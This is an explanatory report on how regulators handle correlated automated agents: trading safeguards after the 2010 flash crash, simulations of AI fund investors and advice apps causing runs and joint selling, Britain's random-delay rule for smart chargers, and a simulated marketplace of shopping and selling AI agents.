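These rules depend on institutions that existed before trading became automated. Shares and futures trade on known venues, and the owner of a program has to join an exchange or go through a broker, so someone who could lose a licence is responsible for every order. The CFTC could give Kirilenko and colleagues account-level records because the exchange already kept them, timestamped to the second. Prices are also easy to measure, so rules can set thresholds that a computer can apply without judgement.

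An authority must also be able to stop trading everywhere at once. The CME could pause E-mini trading on its own because it ran the only market for the contract. Shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 an order delayed on one could go to another. After the crash, CME Group urged regulators to require uniform procedures across all markets. Fourteen exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, now run the price bands together under an SEC-approved plan. Central banks considering new stops for AI trading agents can build on this arrangement, but no equivalent exists for language-model agents that deal with each other on the open internet.

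Exchanges can undo some of the damage from a crash by cancelling trades. On the evening of May 6, 2010, they and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. But traders may withdraw from the market if they can't predict which trades an exchange will cancel. Some firms had withdrawn that afternoon partly because they feared that a cancellation would undo one half of a matched purchase and sale and leave them exposed to the other. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel.

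## Simulated AI investors and the central banks

Price bands and trading halts respond to prices, regardless of who is trading. Central banks are asking whether these safeguards are enough when AI agents make the investment decisions, because agents that share a model or a learning method might all sell at once. Hardly any data exist on such agents in real markets, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. One of the most detailed simulations models a run on a fund. In the working paper *Ex Machina*, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published without endorsing its views, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues put Q-learning investors and language-model investors in the same game.

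### A run on a fund

Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Thirty of them are active and must choose once between redeeming, which pays 1 immediately, and staying until the fund's investments mature. The other 20 always stay. The fund's prospects depend on a number between 0 and 1 called the fundamental, θ, and its investments return 2θ for every 1 invested. To pay a redeeming investor 1, however, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry. The investors who stay bear that loss. If W other investors redeem, one who stays receives

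$$\frac{50 - 1.25\,W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

The fraction is how much of each remaining share is left after the sales. The table shows the payoff calculation for a fund with a fundamental of 0.60.

| Others who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor who stays breaks even if 20 others redeem, so investors should stay if they expect fewer redemptions than that and redeem if they expect more. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both Nash equilibria, but all 50 investors are better off if everyone stays.

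If the fundamental is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, because the investments return less than 1. Above 0.764, which Anand and colleagues round up to 0.77, staying is better even if all 29 others leave. Two equilibria exist only between these values. The range widens as the cost of selling quickly rises. Its upper end would be 0.54 if that cost were 5% instead of 25%, and 0.97 if it were 35%.

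### Q-learning investors leave sound funds

The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. In the first version of the game, the fund always paid exactly what the formula gives. All the programs redeemed when the fundamental was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. An investor who thought each of the others would decide by coin toss would switch at the same point. So the programs abandoned a few funds worth keeping, but they always ended in one of the equilibria.

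In the second version, the fund paid 2 with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, paying nothing. The average return is the same, so investors who care only about the average should behave as before. But the Q-learning investors kept redeeming up to a fundamental of about 0.85, where redeeming is a mistake whatever the others do.

A fund with a fundamental of 0.8 shows how this happens. If everyone stays, it pays 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise defaults and pays nothing, for an average of 1.6. If a program has correctly learned to value staying at 1.6 and its learning rate is 0.1, each default lowers that estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, below the 1 it can get for certain by redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is long, and defaults that come close together can have the same effect. After that the program redeems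 and receives 1, except when it stays at random, which it does less and less often. It therefore collects little of the evidence that would correct its mistake.

A default also hits every program that stayed in that round, so their payoff estimates fall together, and each program that leaves reduces the payoff for the rest. Researchers call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

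The run harms the programs themselves. When the fundamental is 0.8 and all 30 redeem from the fund, each receives 1 instead of an average of 1.6. The 20 investors who never leave also receive less, an average of 1.0 instead of 1.6, because the hurried sales use up most of the fund. Colluding sellers profit at their customers' expense, but nobody gains from the run. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), the ECB's summary of the research, describes the result as a "lose-lose" equilibrium.

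Owners of such programs have little incentive to fix them without being told to, because an owner who repaired only one program would gain very little. If that program stayed while the other 29 left, it would receive 1.05 on average, 0.05 more than by redeeming. The owner would recover the remaining 0.55 only if the other owners repaired theirs too.

Anand and colleagues tested how much the result depends on their assumptions. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming from funds where staying was clearly better. A lower learning rate delayed the run, and the slowest learners had not started one by the end of training, but the researchers think slower learning only postpones the run. In a harsher version, where all investors were active and the fund could run out of cash, the programs redeemed up to a fundamental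 of about 0.95.

The critics of the pricing experiments would probably object, with some justification, that the simulated investors are poor learners. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last ten outcomes make up about two-thirds of an estimate. A fund manager with decades of default records has no reason to rely so heavily on the most recent ones. A supervisor could look for this fault in a trading program, but the experiment doesn't show how many real programs have it.

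### Language-model investors disagree

Anand and colleagues used DeepSeek's R1-0528 for the language-model investors. Every investor was a separate copy with the same prompt, which contained the payoff formula. All of them redeemed when the fundamental was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Default risk made almost no difference, because the models worked out the average return instead of learning from bad experiences.

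When the fundamental was between 0.5 and 0.77, some investors redeemed and others stayed. The researchers used another language model to sort each investor's written reasoning. At a fundamental of 0.55, investors stayed if they expected the others to choose the best outcome for everyone. They redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, gave each option an equal chance, or prepared for the worst. The break-even numbers in their reasoning almost exactly matched the formula, so bad arithmetic did not cause the split. The prompts were identical and the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so they attribute the different answers to tiny numerical variations between runs of the model.

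The evidence that these beliefs caused the decisions is weaker than in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, because Anand and colleagues sorted the texts but did not alter them. The reasoning may partly justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

Fewer investors chose the equivalent of redeeming when the prompt described the same choice as "Action A" and "Action B", without mentioning a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. A prompt that told the original story in ordinary language, without equations, gave about the same results as the original.

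The investors agreed much more once they no longer knew the fundamental exactly. Each received a private reading within 0.05 of the true value and was told that the others' readings were different. In the round that the researchers analysed closely, all 30 reasoned that they should redeem if their reading was below some cutoff, and that the others would do the same. The theory predicts a cutoff of about 0.57.

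The ECB summary states that private readings lead the models to take the same action, but the working paper supports only the narrower claim that the models follow the same rule. At a fundamental of 0.55, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed. The result in that round also fit the theory only loosely, since a cutoff of 0.57 implies 21 or 22 redemptions on average.

A shared rule also makes runs more predictable but does not prevent them. If the readings are accurate to within 0.01, every investor who follows the rule leaves a fund with a fundamental of 0.55, even though each would have received 1.10 if all had stayed. To reduce runs, a regulator could instead make redeeming investors pay the cost of the hurried sale, an approach known as swing pricing. In the game, staying in the fund with a fundamental of 0.60 would then pay 1.20 however many others left. Investors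 would no longer have a reason to fear others leaving, whether those others are people, language models or Q-learning programs. Swing pricing would not prevent the hot stove effect, because a default would still pay nothing.

In *Ex Machina*, investors all decide at once, so none can copy another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents could follow the crowd. Agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but they passed up most of those opportunities. They also made more unprofitable crowd-following trades than agents without the instruction. This evidence on herding is mixed, and it suggests that an owner's ordinary instruction to make money can change how much an agent herds.

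### Advice apps that sell together

The fund investors decide once and know the payoffs. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, instead simulates years of daily trading by the "agentic wealth layer", its term for apps whose agents discuss investments with clients, choose portfolios and place the trades. These apps serve millions of people but run on only a few language models.

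The agents in the simulation are not themselves language models. They follow written rules, and each has a view of 20 American shares. One part of the view is common to all agents, another is common to agents whose models come from the same provider, and the rest is personal to the client. From these parts, Kohli calculates how many independent investors the whole layer is equivalent to:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]}$$

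Here h is the personal part of the view, which Kohli sets at 0.4, and ρ is the overlap between different providers' models, 0.48. Provider concentration, H, is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, 0.66 for consumer chatbots in September 2026. The result is 2.0, so millions of clients have views as varied as those of two independent people. With a very large number of equal providers, H would be close to zero, but the result would still rise only to 3.5.

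The market-wide selling in the simulation came mostly from automatic risk rules, so adding more providers may not prevent it. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a target. If a client's target is 12% a year and the portfolio is swinging at 16%, the agent keeps 12/16, or 75%, of the usual holding. At 24% it keeps half. In addition, 30% of agents halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15%. These rules protect each client, but when many agents apply them to the same data, they sell together, and their selling increases the swings and losses that trigger more selling.

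Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem. With 5% of the market, the fall was 1.8 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. The margin of error on that ratio was 0.79, so it could be anywhere from about 1, meaning almost no difference, to about 2.6.

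The next table shows how several measures changed the fall, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Measure | Change in the fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of a dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A limit on agents' trading after it reaches 20% of daily volume | −35% (±4) |
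| Different settings in the agents' risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Changing the agents' views did not help, because an agent that favours one share usually buys it by selling another, which has little effect on the market as a whole. Adding noise was the worst choice because it also cost clients the equivalent of 2.26% a year. The three measures that worked all acted on the automatic rules or the trades, and together they had no measurable cost to clients. Varied settings worked best for rules triggered by price swings, and slower trading worked best for rules triggered by losses.

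Having more providers did protect against a faulty one. Kohli simulated five days of false bad news affecting one provider's agents. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. A competition authority and a financial supervisor could therefore disagree about concentration and both be right, because they would be considering different kinds of failure.

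Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 decline, the market's lowest point was 1.5 points higher with agents than without, because they had sold early and were buying again before prices reached bottom. The three measures together reduced the extra fall in the 2020 replay to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

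### What is measured and what is assumed

Some of these results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Kohli's agents start with the same risk formula, adjusted only for each client's appetite for risk, so varying the settings could help a lot. If real apps already use different formulas, a rule requiring variety would achieve less. Kohli acknowledges that large-scale data on trading by such agents do not yet exist. The simulation also uses chatbot market shares as a rough substitute for the shares of the models behind investment apps, and its other investors do not look for bargains when the agents sell.

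Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, have simulated traders learn more of their behaviour. Each type of trader has a goal, and reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, finds a strategy for pursuing it. The types include arbitrageurs, small investors who react to news and social media, and traders who break the rules by spoofing or front-running. The simulation is meant to show which goals make a market more stable and which disturb it. Public trading records can't show this directly because they don't label traders by type.

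The simulated traders deal with automated market makers, programs that quote prices by a fixed formula. This reasonably describes some cryptocurrency exchanges, but a program that always follows its formula cannot withdraw from the market the way many trading firms did in the 2010 flash crash.

| Simulation | Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Nothing about the fund or its investors, though the language model is a real one | The number of investors, the returns, the 25% cost of selling quickly and a single decision |
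| Kohli | Share returns from 1990 to 2022, chatbot market shares and published estimates of how far models agree | How much of the market agents manage, how many use each risk rule and how personal their views are |
| Aldridge and colleagues | The data from which the traders learn their strategies | Each trader's goal, and market makers that never change their formula |

The danger also has a different source in each of the three simulations: how an agent learns, the risk rules around it, and the goal its owner sets. A supervisor who collected information on only one of these could easily miss the other two.

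### From existing rules to open questions

In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this on April 1, 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that AI has broad and probably long-term implications for the financial system. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that her letter described scenario analysis and simulations, including tests of whether AI agents would herd and make a sell-off worse. On the same day, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that firms were not yet using agentic AI in ways that endangered the system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

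The simulations became a public project in June 2026. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, where one of the *Ex Machina* researchers works. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Its aims include comparing the agents with simpler rule-following ones, finding out what makes them act alike, and testing ways to change their behaviour. BIS has promised a proof of concept and a report. Its project page, last updated on June 4, listed the work as ongoing, so by then Logos had not yet answered the Bank's questions about herding.

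In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on June 30, Breeden (2026) went further than the April letter. She doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does, and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The experiments with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether to build public objectives into agents' goals, and whether markets need a safeguard that limits or stops trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

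*Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report by Seers, describes the speech as a possible shift toward rules written specifically for AI. But Breeden presented the market-wide stop as a question for research, and the speech contains no draft rule. It mentions a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. Such practices are guidance, which would not by itself give anyone the power to stop an agent.

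*Ex Machina* presents the recommendations of its four researchers, not those of the ECB. They say regulators should collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how the AI's owners train it. Markets should also have safeguards, such as circuit breakers, that work with any type of AI. The researchers want small investors to understand the tools they rely on, and their ECB summary suggests adding questions about this to the questionnaires that European investment firms already give clients.

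### Know your agent

The CFTC held a forum on October 28, 2026, and US regulators face the question of "know your agent", a phrase adapted from "know your customer", the duty of banks to check who their clients are. The equivalent check for an AI agent could cover who owns it, what it may do and how it has behaved before.

Some of the technology exists, such as ERC-8004, a standard from the developers of the Ethereum blockchain for checking an agent's identity and past behavior. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) groups this and other technical standards for agents by the problem each addresses. None of them yet determines which agent gets a resource when many request it at once, which is the problem in a run.

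Knowing who owns an AI investor helps a regulator assign blame but is little help in predicting herding. In the fund game, a regulator could have verified the identity and clean record of all 30 Q-learning investors and still not have predicted the run. It would have needed to know that they all learned in the same way, with the same short memory. A financial stability check would have to record each investor's model and version, how it learns, and the settings of its risk rules. Futures exchanges already know whose account placed an order, so the CFTC would mostly be adding information to existing records.

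### Reasons to expect less trouble

Some traders still called autonomous agents a long way off in November 2026, and Breeden's speech partly supports them. She cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. If a person still decides what to buy, thirty identical agents can't start a run by themselves, although thirty people who read the same AI-written analysis might. A new rule can take years to write, and Breeden warned that the way firms use autonomous AI could change quickly.

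Officials can also argue that good financial rules don't depend on the technology. A price band blocks a one-cent trade whether a person, a fixed program or a language model sent the order. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026), the British authorities gave the committee a similar answer, stressing that existing frameworks already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Two of Kohli's effective measures, slower trading and a limit on agents' share of it, could fit into such a framework. The third is harder to fit because, under existing rules, supervisors examine each firm's risk controls separately and could approve a hundred sensible volatility targets without noticing that they were all the same.

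AI might also make strategies more varied. In the middle range of the fund game, the language models disagreed even though they were identical copies, and agents with different owners, data and instructions could disagree more. Disagreement can help a fund survive. At a fundamental of 0.60, if 15 of the 30 investors leave, those who stay still come out ahead. But varied opinions are not enough if the agents are subject to the same automatic rules. In Kohli's simulation, more personal views slightly increased joint selling, because the agents' opposing trades in individual shares had previously absorbed some of it.

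### Would a market-wide stop help?

None of this research strongly supports a new market-wide halt. Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers but did not test one, and their game suggests that a pause alone would change little. A Q-learning investor would still have the same low estimate of the value of staying invested. The language models would still disagree about what to expect, unless someone used the pause to publish information that gave them a reason to agree.

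Kohli's simulation includes the existing American halt, which stops trading when the market falls 7%. The halt was never triggered in the baseline. Even in an extreme version, in which every agent used the risk rules and large sales moved prices much more, it was triggered on only 0.32% of days. The successful limit applied to the agents' own trading and left everyone else free to buy. Its strictest version reduced the fall by 59% but was in force on more than half of all days, which would make it a permanent restriction. When Kohli combined a looser limit with varied settings and slower trading, the limit was needed on only 0.7% of days.

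The effect of a stop for AI agents alone would also depend on what counts as an AI agent. The ECB summary cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning makes up 60% to 70% of share trading in the US and other major markets. Breeden found autonomous AI mostly in research. A stop that covered all trading based on machine learning would remove most buyers along with the sellers, much as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010, while one that covered only autonomous AI might affect almost no trading. The better case for a market-wide stop is as insurance against a fault that nobody has simulated, such as a bad update to a widely used model. Existing halts already offer some of that insurance, but only after prices have fallen a long way.

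To choose between these measures, authorities need to know which accounts let AI send orders without a person's approval, which models and risk settings those accounts use, and how much they buy and sell in total each day. Kohli tested a warning index that combines such totals with market prices and an estimate of how far trades move those prices. In simulated markets, the index explained 56% of the variation in later joint selling, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. Platforms could keep each client's trades private by reporting only the total, with random noise added. A trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure when there were ten million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many ordinary days.

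That index has so far made successful predictions only in simulated markets, and using it in a real one would require records that link orders to models. With such records, an authority could study AI agents as Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders after the flash crash, and check whether agents with the same model or risk settings sold together. It could also ask a few large platforms to vary risk settings at random across clients who agree to take part, as the SEC varied tick sizes across companies. The authority could then measure how much this spreads out the clients' selling in the next ordinary dip, without waiting for a crash.

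## Smart chargers on the electricity network

Staggering sales by AI investors is only a proposal, but British law has required something similar of electric-car chargers since 2022. Each new home or workplace charger must normally wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging. These chargers are called "smart" because they can shift or slow charging in response to a signal, such as a price, and they can cause problems together even without the ability to learn.

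### Why a million chargers should not start at once

An electricity network has to balance supply and demand from second to second. Britain's large generators spin in step and produce current that alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). If customers suddenly draw more power than the generators are producing, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, which slow down. The frequency then starts to fall at the rate

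$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here f is the frequency, ΔP is the shortfall in power and E is the energy stored in the machines.

A typical home charger draws 7 kW, so a million of them starting together add 7 GW of demand. If the network's spinning machines store 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, roughly the right figure for Britain, the frequency would fall by 1.2 Hz in the first second unless reserves responded. That drop, from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, would reach the level at which automatic equipment begins to cut off customers.

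The British network is run to withstand a sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW of generation, which upsets the balance as much as an equal jump in demand. Seven gigawatts is almost four times that limit, and about 257,000 chargers starting together would reach it. Britain had roughly 160,000 private charge points at the end of 2019, according to BEIS's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), an impact assessment by the department then responsible for energy. The assessment projected sales of about 1.57 million in 2030 alone.

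If the million chargers spread their starts evenly over 600 seconds, about 1,670 start each second, adding about 12 MW of demand. Demand then takes more than two and a half minutes to rise by 1,800 MW, which gives power stations time to respond. But it still rises by the full 7 GW within ten minutes, about two and a half times the 2.8 GW jump in British demand when England's World Cup semi-final ended in 1990.

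Cheap electricity can lead many chargers to start at the same time. BEIS describes a trial called Electric Nation, the largest home-charging trial when it began, in which demand surged at 10 p.m. among drivers who had chosen to delay charging until after the busy hours. The surge was higher than the normal peak at the end of rush hour, but it stayed within the substation's limits, probably because households were using little electricity for other purposes by then.

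### What the regulations require

Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. With a maximum of 1,800 seconds, the million chargers would add about 4 MW of demand a second. The regulation does not specify who may change the maximum. It also does not require every length of delay to be equally likely, although these calculations assume that they are.

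The delay does not apply in three situations:

- The owner or another user has overridden it.
- An equivalent delay has already applied, for example to a price signal that came through a smart meter.
- The charger is providing a fast balancing service, which changes demand to help keep the network stable.

The last exception is necessary because chargers that cut their demand ten minutes after a power station fails would be of little help.

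Regulation 10 requires chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which it defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. The owner can accept, change or remove these hours at first use or at any later time. Chargers sold with an agreement to adjust demand in response to signals can follow that agreement instead.

A default start at 10 p.m. would be legal, even though the surge in the trial occurred at that time. Respondents to the government's consultation had warned of such secondary peaks. The Department for Transport's reply, *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021), explained that defining the peak hours instead of the off-peak hours could encourage sellers to choose different defaults, but regulation 10 does not require them to do so.

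*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which took effect on June 30, 2022, make the seller responsible for compliance and require it to keep a technical file on each model and a ten-year register of sales. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the regulations through compliance notices and civil penalties.

### Why ten minutes?

The ten-minute default was a compromise with drivers. Many respondents to the 2019 consultation supported a random delay, particularly to protect the network as it recovers from a power cut, but they worried about annoying users and asked for a short maximum and an override. The Department for Transport agreed to both, but required chargers to support delays of up to 30 minutes because the default may have to increase as more people buy electric cars.

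BEIS justified the delay by citing the Electric Nation surge and two precedents: the specification for British smart meters and a voluntary standard for smart appliances. It estimated that the delay would cost each maker £20,000, out of its £550,000 to £870,000 in one-off costs for the whole set of regulations. The estimate was low because makers described the delay as a fairly simple change to a charger's built-in software. For 100 makers, the delay would cost about £2 million.

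BEIS estimated that the regulations would bring a net benefit of £500 million over 30 years by moving demand away from expensive hours. It also listed a more stable network as a benefit but did not put a value on it. RPC (2021), the committee that reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the analysis fit for purpose but noted that some assumptions were uncertain. None of this shows that ten minutes is the best length. The evidence was probably good enough for a cheap rule with an adjustable setting, because a wrong first guess is easy to correct.

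### What happened after 2022

Makers reported adopting the feature quickly. In 2021 they told BEIS that very few models had a random delay. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) found that more than 90% of models had the required features by early 2023, excluding security features, which became compulsory later. This figure is based on makers' own reports, and the evaluators did not test the chargers. Some sellers also had temporary permission to keep selling models that did not comply.

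Drivers were more likely to ignore the smart features than to override them. This helps keep the delay in place, because it applies unless someone cancels it. The evaluation covered how makers and buyers responded, but not the load on the network. The government planned to assess the regulations' impact later, in an interim evaluation expected by 2025 and a final one by 2027.

The enforcement authority, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, was still working out how to check compliance. Its *Assessing compliance with the EVSCP Regulations 2021* (2026) presents options for testing chargers, which it had commissioned from the testing company TÜV SÜD. A random delay is harder to check than a plug because one test run can't show whether a four-minute wait was random. An inspector needs to observe many starts, preferably on several chargers, since identical chargers could all produce the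 same "random" sequence.

The government now plans to bring chargers, home batteries and electric heating under one set of regulations, which would require a random delay of up to ten minutes wherever devices might act together. The minimum requirements are due to apply from December 31, 2027, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026).

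### Randomness, schedules and prices

A short delay slows the jump in demand but does not lower the new peak. On a hypothetical street with 100 electric cars, each car needs two hours of charging at 7 kW between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the local transformer can spare 300 kW. If the cars start only a few minutes apart, they will soon all be charging at once and drawing 700 kW.

| Method | Highest load from charging |
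|---|---|
| All start at midnight | 700 kW |
| All start at midnight, with a random delay of up to ten minutes | 700 kW, reached over ten minutes |
| Each starts at a random time between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. | About 233 kW on average from midnight to 4 a.m., but sometimes above 300 kW |
| A scheduler charges four groups of 25 in turn | 175 kW |

The scheduler works best, but it requires data on each car's needs and control over its charging. Random starts throughout the night need no communication and work nearly as well, with about a 3% chance of exceeding 300 kW at any given moment between midnight and 4 a.m. The ten-minute delay does not help this transformer.

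A local price that rises with the load could also spread out the charging, but only if the chargers do not all respond at once. If each charger moves to whichever hour was cheapest the night before, and midnight was crowded, all 100 cars charge at 2 a.m. instead. The 700 kW peak moves to 2 a.m. too, and the next night it moves again. If only a tenth of the chargers update their hour each night, the load could even out.

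In *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2011), Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues simulated software agents that schedule appliances and heating in British homes, using average consumption profiles for 26 million households. When each agent finds the best schedule for its own home, they can all arrive at similar schedules and create new peaks. When the simulated agents coordinated how they adapted to prices, without a central controller, peak household demand fell by up to 17% and carbon emissions by up to 6%. The demand profiles describe real homes, but the agents' behaviour was simulated, so the 17% is not a forecast for a real network. A supplier would also have to get millions of devices from different makers to adapt in a compatible way.

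### Licences for firms that control many devices

The Department for Transport acknowledged in 2021 that rules for devices alone could not fully protect the network. A company that controls a million chargers can change the demand from all of them with one signal, and a fault in its systems or an attack on them could do the same. An attacker might also target the remote setting for the delay, since reducing it to zero would remove the protection. The next step was therefore to regulate the companies that control the chargers.

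In August 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero confirmed its plan for a load control licence, with conditions on cyber security, finances and the fair treatment of customers. It intended to put the regulations before Parliament that autumn. If Parliament agrees, applications will open in March 2027, and companies will need the licence from March 2028. Ofgem, the energy regulator, will run the scheme, and its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) sets out how. If Ofgem does not decide on an application within the 12-month transition period, the company will get the licence automatically.

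The government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand from consumers by 2030, and 12 GW is almost seven times the 1.8 GW loss that the network is run to withstand. A reform that makes suppliers pay for electricity half-hour by half-hour will also encourage them to offer prices that vary more during the day.

One planned exemption from licensing could leave a gap, because it covers companies that control devices for the customer's benefit and not to provide services to network operators or electricity traders. An independent app that moves its customers' charging to the cheapest half-hour might therefore need no licence, although a million cars starting to charge together would have the same effect on the network whoever benefits. The government has also removed "controlling the timing of sending a load control signal" from the definition of the licensed activity, according to its summary of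 the decisions, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*. Companies that send the signals would presumably still be covered. In August, the exemption was still a draft open for comment.

### When data centres disconnected together

Demand can also drop suddenly. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia disconnected from the network almost simultaneously. A fault on a high-voltage line triggered the disconnection. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, and nearby customers experienced six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds.

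The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's large power networks, found that the data centres' own protection systems had switched them to backup power, and that the network had not cut them off. In a common design, the system counts voltage dips, and after three within a minute it moves the servers to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. This setting is sensible for one data centre because it protects the servers from an unreliable supply, but in this case dozens of data centres experienced the same dips.

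This was automatic protection and involved no learning agent. Because supply exceeded demand, the frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. The disturbance was manageable, but a larger group of data centres with the same settings could cause a more serious one.

NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in 2024. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how network companies should study these customers and connect them safely. The companies had to respond to the alert, but its recommendations were not binding standards. A random delay would suit data centres poorly, because servers need protection within a fraction of a second. Data centres could instead use different thresholds, or equipment that tolerates more dips, and reconnect in stages.

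### Why a simple rule was possible

The charger case had advantages that most of the others lack. Engineers can measure the frequency and calculate how a sudden 7 GW would change it, without guessing how the chargers' software works. It is harder to judge whether a price of 1.70 is an overcharge, because that depends on how readily customers would switch sellers. The charger rule also inconveniences drivers very little, since a car that is plugged in all night can usually start charging nine minutes late.

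The number of charger makers was manageable, though not small. BEIS counted 90 to 100, with about 1,000 models between them, but the three largest accounted for about 70% of home chargers installed with government grants in 2020, down from 95% in 2014. The government could reach every maker by regulating the sale of new chargers, before most of the expected chargers existed.

That approach leaves out chargers sold before June 2022, public chargers, rapid chargers and ordinary charging cables. BEIS expected its rules to push a few drivers toward ordinary cables by making the cheapest charge points more expensive. No law requires a delay when a car's own timer starts charging through one of these cables.

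A random delay also works only where it doesn't matter who starts first. The last charger to start still gets its electricity, but an AI agent that waits nine minutes to book the last hotel room may find it gone.

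## Agents that deal with each other across organisations

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which each customer has an AI agent that shops for them and each business has one that sells for it. The shopping agents mostly bought from whichever business sent the first offer, so going first matters much more here than on the electricity network.

### A market of buying and selling agents

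The researchers, nearly all of them at Microsoft, gave the larger version of the market 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. All the data were synthetic. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned some of the businesses it found, received priced offers and paid for one. At the start, it had no information about which businesses provided the extras or what they charged, and the business's agent had no information about the customer's budget.

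A purchase gives the customer a utility of

$$U = V \times F - P$$

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a complete purchase, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, V is $22. A diner who wants flautas and live music gains $10 by paying $12 at a restaurant that has music, but loses $9 by paying $9 at one that doesn't, because an incomplete purchase counts as worthless.

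The measure of welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. It excludes the businesses' revenue, so moving a dollar from a restaurant to a diner counts as an improvement.

Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models, all from 2025 or earlier, with five runs per experiment. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest business with the right items without checking whether it offered the desired extras. When given the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could therefore communicate and make payments well enough, but they had trouble finding the right business.

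Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from 3 restaurants to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better purchases.

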